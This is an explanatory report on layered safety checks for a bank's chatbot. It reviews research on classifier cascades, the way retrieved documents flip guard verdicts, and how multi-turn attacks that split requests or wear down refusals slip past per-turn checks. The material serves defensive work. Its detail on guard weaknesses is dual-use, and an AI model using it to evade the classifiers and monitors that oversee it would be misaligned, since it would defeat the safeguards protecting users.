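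These results are of limited use to the bank, partly because nobody in Yang's test adapted attacks to the guardrails. The figures also describe shared misses, which matter most in a chain where any check can block, whereas the precision of the bank's cascade depends on shared false alarms. Two checks could easily miss different frauds while flagging the same innocent customers. Independence also helps little if a check is weak. The rule layer missed 52.9% on one set of actions it hadn't been built for.

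The less often a check fails, the harder it is to measure whether its errors coincide with another's. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a guard model blocked 96% of the attacks on one target, which left very few failures to correlate with those of other safeguards. They regard this as an open problem.

### Anthropic's cascade

The best-documented cascade in real use is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), which Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic developed to stop the company's Claude models from helping people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team built it in steps and measured what each change contributed.

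The first step was to replace separate input and output classifiers with the exchange classifier. This classifier reads the request and then, as Claude writes the answer, checks each batch of tokens together with the request.

To compare designs, the team paid outside testers to look for ways to make Claude answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Testers found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, about half the rate. The comparison is rough because two is a small number and the classifiers protected different Claude models. The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute because a larger model had to process every answer.

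The team then added a first classifier that is about a third of the size of the main one and takes less compute to run. It reads every exchange and escalates about 10% of them to the main classifier. This cascade is one-sided, meaning the first classifier can't refuse anything itself. The team could therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks without refusing many ordinary users.

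If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 for the first-stage classifier plus 0.1 for the escalated exchanges, or about 0.43. The first-stage classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on every exchange. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. A more efficient main classifier alone reduced it by a factor of 3, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and any other changes.

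To reduce computation further, the team used a linear probe as the first stage. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Since one flag is enough to stop an answer, a single odd word could cause a false alarm. The probe therefore uses a moving average of its scores over recent tokens, which stays low unless several tokens in a row look harmful.

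When the averaged score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Unlike in the bank's example, the second verdict is not final. The software combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The classifier never receives the probe's score, so that score can't affect its output as an early label could in a classifier chain. But a very high probe score can still outweigh a mildly reassuring classifier score.

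| System | Compute, compared with separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then main classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Its refusal rate comes from a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Its vulnerability rate is the lowest in the table but is based on a single discovery in about 198,000 attempts.

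Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in an earlier Anthropic publication. The improvement is smaller in their own table, where the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of queries and both intermediate systems refused fewer than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves compute, though it may have slightly increased refusals.

To test whether the probe and the external classifiers make the same mistakes, the team also compared how each classifier ranked about 7,000 exchanges, taken from testers' attempts to get harmful answers, from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the small external classifier's than the two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. The team concludes that a probe and an external classifier make more independent errors than two external classifiers do. Averaging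 the probe's score with the small classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers' scores.

All of these classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs, which are Claude's activations for the probe and text for the external classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that checks of different kinds overlap less. The team chose the weights for each average using the same exchanges they tested on, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, although equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier.

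However, the 7,000 exchanges were all attempts to get harmful answers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the probe and the external classifiers raise false alarms on the same requests. The one relevant result is less encouraging, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If the second classifier also tends to flag the chemistry questions that the probe flags, the cascade has the same problem that cut the bank's precision to 46.3%.

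### Google's cascade for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Google DeepMind, January 2026) uses both thresholds in a cascade that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each prompt. The cascade passes prompts with low scores, treats those with high scores as attacks, and leaves the rest to a separate call to a Gemini model with a detection prompt.

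The researchers set the two thresholds separately, which works better than sending every prompt within some distance of the probe's ordinary cut-off to the language model. They start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model, and sort the prompts by probe score. They then remove calls step by step, either by allowing the lowest-scoring remaining prompts without calling the language model or by flagging the highest-scoring ones the same way. At each step they choose the option that adds the least error. Some steps even reduce the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong. Repeating this until no calls remain gives the lowest error available for each amount of compute.

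Error is measured as a weighted average over nine test sets, with a weight of 50 for a false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for a rate of missed attacks, and 2 for a false alarm rate on harmless security questions. The probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had 2.04%, but the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Together they reached a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The setting with the lowest error sends about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

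The error bars overlap for most of these settings, so there is good evidence that the cascade matches Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate. Still, the separate results suggest why combining the two parts could work better than using either alone.

| Error rate on selected test sets | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
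| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks that develop over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks that use known methods of evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |

Flash raises about twice as many false alarms as the probe on security questions, while the probe misses about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash. So each check can help where the other is weak. But these separate rates don't show how often both checks fail on the same prompt.

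The choice of weights also affects which check looks better. In an appendix, the researchers reduce the weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1 and choose the probe's threshold again. The probe's error is then 0.88% and Flash's is 1.32%, which reverses their order. A company that copied the thresholds from this cascade would also adopt Google's judgment of how serious a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

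### When the uncertain cases are the wrong ones to send

A two-threshold cascade relies on the assumption that B is most useful where A is unsure. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* how this assumption can fail. In their tests, A is a probe on a small language model, used to detect high-stakes conversations, and B is Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model.

In one test case, the probe correctly gave a radiology report about a wrist a low score, while the larger model wrongly gave it a score of almost 1. The probe's score was still among the more uncertain ones in its batch, so a cascade based on uncertainty would have replaced it with the larger model's wrong score. In another case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe wrongly classified the conversation as low-stakes and the larger model classified it correctly, but the probe's score looked so certain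 that the cascade would not have sent the conversation to the larger model.

Pona and colleagues therefore estimate directly how much B would help. They define the delegation value of a case as

v = probability B gives the correct label − probability A gives the correct label

For the wrist report v was −0.95, and for the car it was +1.00. Calculating v requires the correct label, which isn't known for a live request. So the team trained a second probe to predict v, using past cases where they knew the label and had both scores. Their cascade runs B only when the predicted v exceeds a threshold.

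When B could run on at most 35% of cases, this method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than routing by uncertainty. Its AUROC, the probability that a random high-stakes case scores higher than a random low-stakes one, was 4.0 points higher. The team chose the threshold so that the cascade stays within its limit on B's use with 90% confidence, as long as live requests resemble those used to set the threshold.

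They also tried a weak B, a model with about 1 billion parameters that often did worse than the probe. Treating its verdict as final made the results worse. Averaging the two scores halves both the damage when B is wrong and the benefit when B is right. The new method did better because it can leave part of its budget unused. In the bank's example, making B's verdict final was reasonable only because B was assumed to be good at judging the requests that A flags.

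### Which gains in precision are measured

None of these experiments measured precision on real traffic, though Anthropic's trial comes closest. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refused 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. Compared with refusing everything the probe escalated, the second stage must have multiplied precision by 110 times the share of escalated harmful exchanges that it refused. If it refused 90% of them, precision rose about 99-fold.

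That is a large gain, but the starting point is unknown. Out of 100,000 queries, the system refuses 50. If 40 of those are harmful, precision is 80%, and if 5 are, it is 10%. Cunningham and colleagues present the low refusal rate as a low false positive rate, which is fair as an upper limit because false alarms can't outnumber refusals. To find the precision, someone would have to judge whether each exchange in a sample of refusals was harmful.

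Google's researchers measured false positive rates on test sets, but calculating precision from those rates also requires a realistic base rate. Pona and colleagues used test sets with equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases, so precision on them would be a poor guide to precision on traffic in which harm is rare. In all of this work, researchers measured the savings in compute but only inferred the gains in precision.

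Companies that sell tools for building chains publish even less evidence. LiteLLM's documentation gives no figures for its pipelines' effect on precision. Anthropic and Google have published error and refusal rates, but these are for their own models, policies and traffic, so a bank can't assume its checks would do as well.

The most important missing number is how often B flags harmless requests that A has flagged. The bank could estimate it with fairly little work by running B on 300 such requests. If the two checks' errors are independent, B should flag about 6. If B flags about 60, the bank should expect a precision closer to 46% than to 90%.

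## How surrounding text and the results of other rules change a check

In the bank's cascade, check B might be more accurate than check A partly because it reads the whole conversation instead of one message. Whether a sentence from the chatbot is harmful can depend on the request it answers, the documents the customer supplied, or the result of another rule.

### One sentence, two verdicts

Suppose the chatbot writes, "Yes, you can do that without telling her." The reply is harmless if the customer asked about opening a savings account as a surprise for his daughter, but harmful if he asked about using his mother's password to move money out of her account.

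A document supplied by the user can make the same kind of difference. "Your account is locked. Reply with your passcode to unlock it" is attempted fraud if the chatbot sends it unprompted. But if the customer pasted in a suspicious message in Polish and asked for a translation, the same words are an accurate translation that may help him recognise a scam. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines cases like this one. In one set of experiments, automatic tools such as Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, were not accurate enough to label the responses, so human annotators labelled them.

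Sometimes the correct result of a check depends on the result of another rule. "Your balance is £1,240" is a normal reply to a customer who has passed the bank's identity check, but it leaks personal data if it is sent to anyone who hasn't.

A guard that receives only the reply can't distinguish these cases, and some products send it nothing else. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* describes output checks in which a language model receives the assistant's reply without the request, earlier turns, system prompt or data from tools. Databricks chose this design to keep the input small and the check fast, and warns that the check can't detect an attack that develops over several messages. The design also limits Databricks' ready-made check for invented facts. If the chatbot quotes a fee from one of the bank's documents, the check can't compare the fee with the document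 and must rely on what the language model learned in training.

### Judging an answer together with its request

A researcher could measure what the request contributes by running one guard model on a set of answers alone, then on the same answers with their requests. No such comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to be available. Anthropic's exchange classifier did better than separate input and output classifiers, but it was also a larger model, so its results don't isolate the effect of the request.

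In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse comparison, in which a guard always receives the request and sometimes the answer too. They collected answers from seven openly available models to about 6,000 prompts and used a language model to label whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 prompts, or 8.5% of the total, led any of the seven models to give a harmful answer. Only 18 led all seven to do so. A guard that reads only the request therefore can't determine whether the answer will be harmful, because that depends on which model answers.

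The team then trained five classifiers on requests paired with their answers, and tested each one with and without the answer. For four of them, including the answer raised precision from 46–49% to 58–64%, and recall rose too. Precision rose far more for the fifth, which was based on Llama Guard 3. Given only the requests, it raised roughly 3,000 flags and caught 212 of the test set's approximately 249 harmful answers. Given the answers as well, it raised only about 290 flags and caught 218.

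The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, especially for Llama Guard 3, because the classifiers were trained on both texts but tested on only one. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier trained on requests alone might do better. They also found that with only the first 30% of an answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full score on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds. A check on a streamed reply could therefore often stop a harmful answer early.

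Even a guard that receives both the prompt and the answer may base its verdict on only one of them. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless. Before corrective training, the guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs. In all the others it gave both answers the same verdict, which suggests that it was mostly judging the prompt. In a later version of the guard, 37.4% of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer, when there was little of the answer to judge.

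Corrective training taught the guard to use the answer. The corrected model had 72.6% recall on answers that turn harmful partway, compared with 47.6% for an equal blend of the original and corrected models. But its average F1 score on standard tests was lower, at 76.3 compared with 81.0 for the blend. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are high.) If the bank adds the request to its output check, it should confirm that a harmless answer to a suspicious request still passes.

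### Adding retrieved documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to a request and adds them to the model's prompt. A guard placed after that step may receive the documents too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether harmless documents change a guard's verdicts when they should not.

The team used five guards: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guards. Each guard first judged 6,795 harmful requests alone. It then judged each request together with five related passages from Wikipedia. If the two verdicts on a request differed, the team counted a flip:

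flip rate = number of items whose verdict changes / number of items

Each output guard judged the same answer twice, once with the original request and once with the request plus the documents.

Input verdicts flipped in 10.9% of cases on average, ranging from 3% to 24% across the five guards. Output verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases, ranging from 5% to 15%. A flip can correct a mistake or cause one, so the team also checked which verdicts were right. On average, 72% of the input flips went from right to wrong. The team labelled a sample of 150 output flips by hand, and 64% of those went from right to wrong.

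Llama Guard 4 was the least stable input guard. Adding the documents changed its verdict on 24% of the harmful requests, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong, for a net increase of about 19 missed requests per hundred. But as an output guard, it was the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so a guard's stability in one position does not reliably predict its stability in another.

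The researchers repeated the input test with 1,569 harmless requests, chosen because they resemble harmful ones. About 14% of verdicts flipped, but only 33% of those flips were from right to wrong. The two results suggest that encyclopedia text makes input guards more likely to answer "safe". That reduces false alarms and increases misses, as raising a threshold would, but the bank didn't choose the new setting, and it changes with every document.

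She and colleagues tested single documents that a search had selected as relevant, and separately tested sets of five documents drawn at random. One relevant document caused most of the flips that larger numbers of relevant documents caused. For gpt-oss-20B as an output guard, for example, the flip rate was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. Five random documents caused somewhat fewer flips than five relevant ones for most guards, but more for Llama Guard 4 as an input guard. The researchers conclude that even one harmless, irrelevant document is enough to cause significant damage, but they did not test a single random document. One seems likely to cause flips too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

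The team tried two fixes. Giving gpt-oss-120B more computation for reasoning lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. The smaller gpt-oss model often used up its token allowance before it reached a verdict. A prompt telling the guard to ignore any retrieved documents reduced flips for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But for four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

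Nobody appears to have published a retest on newer guard models, so the 2025 figures may not describe the guards that companies use now. The figures also apply only to policies under which the documents should not affect the verdict. In the translation example, a guard that changes its verdict after reading the customer's document is working correctly.

### Rules that depend on other rules

A policy can also make one rule's verdict depend on another's. In a simple version from *GLiGuard* (2026), one part of the model labels an answer safe or unsafe, and another looks for specific categories of harm. If the second part finds one, it overrides a "safe" label. The override raised F1 on one test of harmful answers from 88.9 to 91.0, but lowered it slightly on three others, and the average stayed at 82.7. The override caught some harmful answers but added enough false alarms to cancel the gain.

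Written policies often contain more complicated dependencies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can apply them. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. For each conversation and policy, a model must list every rule the chatbot violated.

- Level 0 has rules that a model can judge one at a time. About half concern something the chatbot actually did or had to do, and the rest are on the same topic but don't apply.
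- Level 1 keeps those rules and adds dependencies. An exception can cancel another rule in certain circumstances and set a different requirement. A conditional rule can make another rule stricter.
- Level 2 has the same kinds of rules, but expresses them through an invented regulatory framework with its own definitions. A model can't rely on what it already knows about privacy law or fraud.

The team tested ten leading general-purpose models and five guard models that accept a developer's own policy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model listed exactly the right set of violated rules. For the last three columns, the model judged one rule per call, and software combined the answers. Three of the guards can't return a list of rules, so the team tested them only this way.

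| Model | Whole policy: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | One rule per call: level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 | – | – | – |
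| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 | – | – | – |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B (guard) | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (guard) | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B (guard) | – | – | – | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
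| DynaGuard-8B (guard) | – | – | – | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen (guard) | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Listing exactly the right set is a strict standard. An average level 0 policy has 16 rules. If a model judged each one with 96% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 52% of the time. With the 29 rules of an average level 1 policy, that would fall to 31%. The number of rules alone could therefore explain much of the drop between those levels. It explains little of the second drop, because level 2 policies have only about four more rules than level 1 policies.

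The kinds of errors the models made are better evidence that dependencies are hard. At level 0, nearly all errors involved rules about what the chatbot did or had to do. At level 1, exceptions became the largest source of errors for most models. Conditional rules caused more errors at level 2, where GPT-5.5 often listed the conditional rule as violated instead of the rule it modified. This kind of false alarm rose from 2% of cases at level 1 to 26% at level 2.

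The benchmark's labels come from majority votes among three language models. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with more than 90% of the labels, so some apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how trained people perform on the same task.

### How a wrong first answer spoils the second

One SafePyramid conversation shows how an error passes from one rule to another. A user wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. In the first turn, the chatbot mentions the Euralia Privacy Act, a strict law in a fictional country. In the fifth turn, the user asks how to anonymise the data to avoid asking for consent. The chatbot suggests distorting the voices, but adds that this doesn't replace consent under strict laws.

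The level 1 policy includes these two rules, slightly simplified here:

- Base rule: the chatbot must not provide anonymisation methods as a way to avoid consent.
- Exception: if the conversation names a specific strict privacy law and the user later asks about anonymisation, the base rule doesn't apply. The chatbot must instead provide the methods and warn that they may not replace consent.

A guard must first check whether the exception's condition holds. It does, because the chatbot named the law in the first turn. The guard then stops applying the base rule and checks for the warning, which the chatbot gave. The guard should therefore find that the chatbot violated neither rule.

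Suppose the guard receives only the fifth turn. It finds no named law, so it rules out the exception and applies the base rule. The chatbot did provide methods for avoiding consent, so the guard reports a violation. The guard reads the fifth turn accurately, but its wrong answer about the exception leads it to apply the wrong rule.

A guard can also make the opposite error and apply an exception whose condition has not been met. Another exception in the same policy lifts the ban on providing storage code if a senior engineer has ordered the work and the user supplies a ticket number to prove it. The user mentions the engineer but gives no ticket number, so the ban still applies. A guard that noticed only the engineer would lift the ban and miss a violation. Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in 43% of the GPT-5.5 exception errors they sampled.

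Suppose a guard judges the condition correctly 90% of the time and the rule it then applies correctly 95% of the time. If choosing the wrong rule always reverses the right verdict, the final verdict is correct when both answers are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

In 0.5% of cases, the guard reaches the right verdict through two mistakes. Checking only final verdicts would miss these mistakes, and correcting only the second answer would make those verdicts wrong.

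### One call for all the rules or one for each

In July 2024, with a live pilot approaching, the GOV.UK Chat team chose to check all its rules in a single call. Testers had drawn problematic answers from the chatbot that the team didn't think it could prevent by rewording the main prompt. *Output guardrails* reports that a single call to GPT-4o had given good accuracy in tests, though separate calls would have allowed a different model for each rule. The team left the order and relative importance of the rules for later investigation. That is reasonable if the rules are independent, but a policy with exceptions also has to specify which rules override others.

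Databricks advises the opposite, "One prompt, one concern", so that a developer can adjust, audit or switch off each guardrail separately. But its gateway allows at most three blocking guardrails and one rewriting guardrail on each side of the model, so a policy with 29 separate rules wouldn't fit.

In SafePyramid, whether it is better to judge the whole policy at once or one rule per call appears to depend on the model and the policy. At level 1, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B found the exact set of violations in 2.0% of cases when it judged the whole policy and in 42.3% when it judged one rule per call. GPT-5.5 improved from 35.3% to 51.5%. At level 0, where no rule depends on another, separate calls still raised GPT-OSS-Safeguard's score by about 8 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.5's by about 6. At level 2, they helped GPT-OSS-Safeguard somewhat and made little difference to GPT-5.5.

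Splitting up the work accounts for only part of these gains at level 1. In the one-rule test, Zhang and colleagues also organised the relevant parts of the policy in advance, so the model didn't have to search the full list for rules that affected the one it was judging. A bank that sent each rule without its exceptions would get the wrong verdict whenever an exception applied. The method also needs about 29 calls instead of one for an average level 1 policy.

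One compromise is to group each rule with the exceptions and conditions that affect it. If the bank has 20 rules, with 12 that stand alone and 8 that form three linked groups, it could check the 12 in one call and each group in a separate call, for four calls in total. SafePyramid didn't test this arrangement, but GPT-5.5's results suggest that a strong model can judge the unconnected rules together.

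### How much context to pass, and in what form

The evidence favours giving an output check the request as well as the answer, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. Customers' requests are usually short, so including them adds little computation. When a rule depends on something earlier in the conversation, the check also needs that passage or a reliable record of the fact. For example, the bank's software already records whether a customer has passed the identity check, so it can pass on that result instead of leaving a language model to infer it.

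A check for harmful requests probably works better without retrieved documents if its policy doesn't call for them. Sending one document instead of five would help little, since one already caused most of the flips. But a check on whether a reply matches the bank's terms needs those terms, and a check on a translation needs the original. The bank could give documents only to the checks that need them.

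A check also needs its input marked to show what each piece of text is. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a layout that places the policy and the conversation between separate markers. Its instructions tell the model to treat both as data and to ignore any attempt within them to change its role. In tests by She and colleagues, by contrast, the documents and the request were in the same user message, even when the prompt told the guard to ignore the documents. Separate markers might have reduced the flips, but the team didn't test them.

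The same layout produces one verdict on the user's intent and another on the content, then flags the conversation if either is positive. The bank could keep the two verdicts separate and let through a safe refusal to a malicious request. It could also check whether an exception's condition holds, whether the chatbot broke the base rule, and whether it met the exception's requirement, then combine the answers in ordinary code. The answer about the condition could still be wrong, but a developer could find the mistake.

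## How checks keep a record of risk across a session

Suppose a man tells a bank's chatbot that he is helping his mother with her account. Over eight messages, he asks for details such as which branch she uses, who pays her pension, what day the money arrives and which phone number the bank has for her. A classifier scores each message at about 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5, because a helpful son might ask any one of these questions. A chain that judges each message separately therefore allows all eight, even though the answers together would let a stranger impersonate her on the phone.

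Session state is meant to fill this gap. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls the failure Conversational Risk Accumulation and defines it by three conditions: the session as a whole breaks the policy, every turn scores below the turn threshold, and a score that takes earlier turns into account can exceed its own threshold. The last condition excludes harm that no record of the conversation could reveal.

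Guard models miss harm that is spread across several steps. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that operate computers, splits each task into steps that look harmless. None of the guard models in its tests flagged more than 5% of the opening steps.

### Why an average is the wrong record

If the bank saved every turn's score and acted on the average, repeating a suspicious message would not raise the result. Eight messages at 0.3 average 0.3, the same as one such message. Giving recent turns more weight doesn't fix this, because a weighted average can never exceed the highest score in it, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*. Corll tried a weighted average on nine handwritten attacks with a threshold of 0.7. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5, although every user turn in those five matched a suspicious pattern.

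Corll's alternative adds evidence instead of averaging it:

session score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns that match a pattern + 0.15 × (number of pattern categories matched − 1)

The formula also gives bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-identical messages, and caps the total at 1. Four turns that each score 0.5 in the same category now reach 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the software blocks the request. Four turns with a single score of 0.3 reach only 0.41.

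On 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, the formula detected 90.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless conversations. Its precision was 81.5% with attacks making up 5.5% of the test set, but would fall to 43% at the same error rates if attacks made up 1% of conversations. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from sentences in an existing collection, so they may be easier to recognise than a real attacker's conversation.

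The patterns match phrases such as "override authorized". On two other datasets, whose attacks use ordinary language, the formula detected no attacks. The man asking about his mother would also score zero on every turn, so no method of adding up his scores would flag him. The record needs some measure of where the conversation is going.

### Three signals and a weighted sum

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik's framework measures three things after each turn.

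The first is drift from the opening intent. Software converts the user's opening request and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The next signal is accumulated disclosure. The software keeps a graph of the people, organisations and places in the chatbot's replies, with a list of attributes for each, such as a person's employer, location and phone number. Each attribute has a weight, from 0.05 for public information to 0.35 for restricted information. For each entity, the software multiplies the total weight disclosed so far by the square of the share of attributes disclosed, so the last few facts count most because they complete a profile.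 It then divides the sum of these results by the maximum possible weight. If the mother has six attributes of equal weight, three disclosures give a score of 0.125 and five give 0.58.

Finally, the software looks for a falling refusal rate, which can mean that a user is wearing the chatbot down. It uses keywords to mark replies that contain refusals, fits a straight line through the marks for recent turns, and reverses the sign of the slope so that a falling rate gives a positive number. A chatbot that has never refused gets the same flat result as one that refuses at a steady rate.

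The framework rescales drift and the refusal trend to between 0 and 1, and by default combines the signals as follows:

session score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × refusal trend

Suppose the man has learned five of the six facts. Raw drift is 0.4, which rescales to 0.2, and the refusal rate is flat, which rescales to 0.5. His session scores 0.07 + 0.26 + 0.10 = 0.43, just below the default warning level of 0.45. The sixth fact raises it to 0.62, but by then he has the whole profile. The disclosure score can also fall while the man still knows everything he learned. If the graph gains a second person with six attributes of her own, the maximum possible weight doubles and the score drops by about half.

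The team's other way of combining the signals is a small recurrent network, which processes the turns in order and carries a set of numbers from each turn to the next as its memory. At each turn it receives eight inputs: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly disclosed entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from whatever turn-level filter the chain already has. The record therefore includes the 0.3 that the bank's classifier gives each of the man's messages, which a chain of separate checks would discard. The network can also learn combinations that a weighted sum can't represent, such as drift mattering more when disclosures are also rising.

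### How well the framework detects attacks

The framework's benchmark has 1,200 sessions of eight user turns each. Half are attacks, of three types: splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, wearing down refusals, and collecting facts about a person. The other half are harmless counterparts on matching topics, so a detector can't succeed by noticing that attacks are longer. The team generated the sessions from templates, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the templates for a second version.

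The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless session. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to score harmless sessions higher than attacks. The "type-blind" network is a variant trained to ignore differences between types of attack.

| Detector | Original benchmark | Paraphrased benchmark | Human-written attacks |
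|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| Network | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| Type-blind network | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), whole transcript | – | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B), whole transcript | – | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

(The two guard models' results in the middle column come from a larger version of the benchmark with five types of attack.)

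The weighted sum was close to useless on the original benchmark. With its threshold set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins. It ranked the split-up requests and the worn-down refusals almost perfectly, but scored 0.159 on fact-collecting. The harmless twins of the fact-collecting attacks were about famous people such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names and places in them than in the attacks, which had fictional targets. As a result, it rated a pupil's biography homework as riskier than building a profile of a private person. Better weights helped only partly. The best combination the team found for the five-type version put 95% of the weight on the refusal trend and scored 0.784.

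That refusal trend rests on weak measurements. The team compared the keyword signal with Llama Guard 3's labels on 200 turns, and the two agreed on 11.5% of them, no better than chance given how often each flagged a turn. Chance agreement that low means one must have flagged nearly every turn and the other almost none. The comparison is slightly unfair because Llama Guard labels text as safe or unsafe, while the keywords detect refusals. But it gives no reason to trust the keyword signal, and the team advises calibrating it against a trained refusal classifier.

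The network's score fell from 0.993 to 0.829 after paraphrasing, which suggests that it had partly learned the wording of the templates. The type-blind variant was somewhat less accurate on the original sessions, but its accuracy did not drop when the wording changed.

The human-written test used 750 three-turn attacks from one collection and 222 harmless three-turn chats from another. The network had not been trained on either. Its 0.919 is a good result, far better than Llama Guard 3's, but the weighted sum's 0.063 is a reason for caution. The weighted sum ranked almost every pair the wrong way round and would score 0.937 with its sign reversed, so the attacks and the harmless chats must differ greatly on the simple signals. In a similar comparison, the team had found that the harmless chats wandered more between topics. The network may have told the two collections apart partly by such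 differences, which wouldn't help it find an attack among a bank's own conversations.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. With the threshold carried over from the benchmark, the network caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks and flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats. Resetting the threshold to catch 90% of those attacks raised the share of harmless chats flagged to 16.2%.

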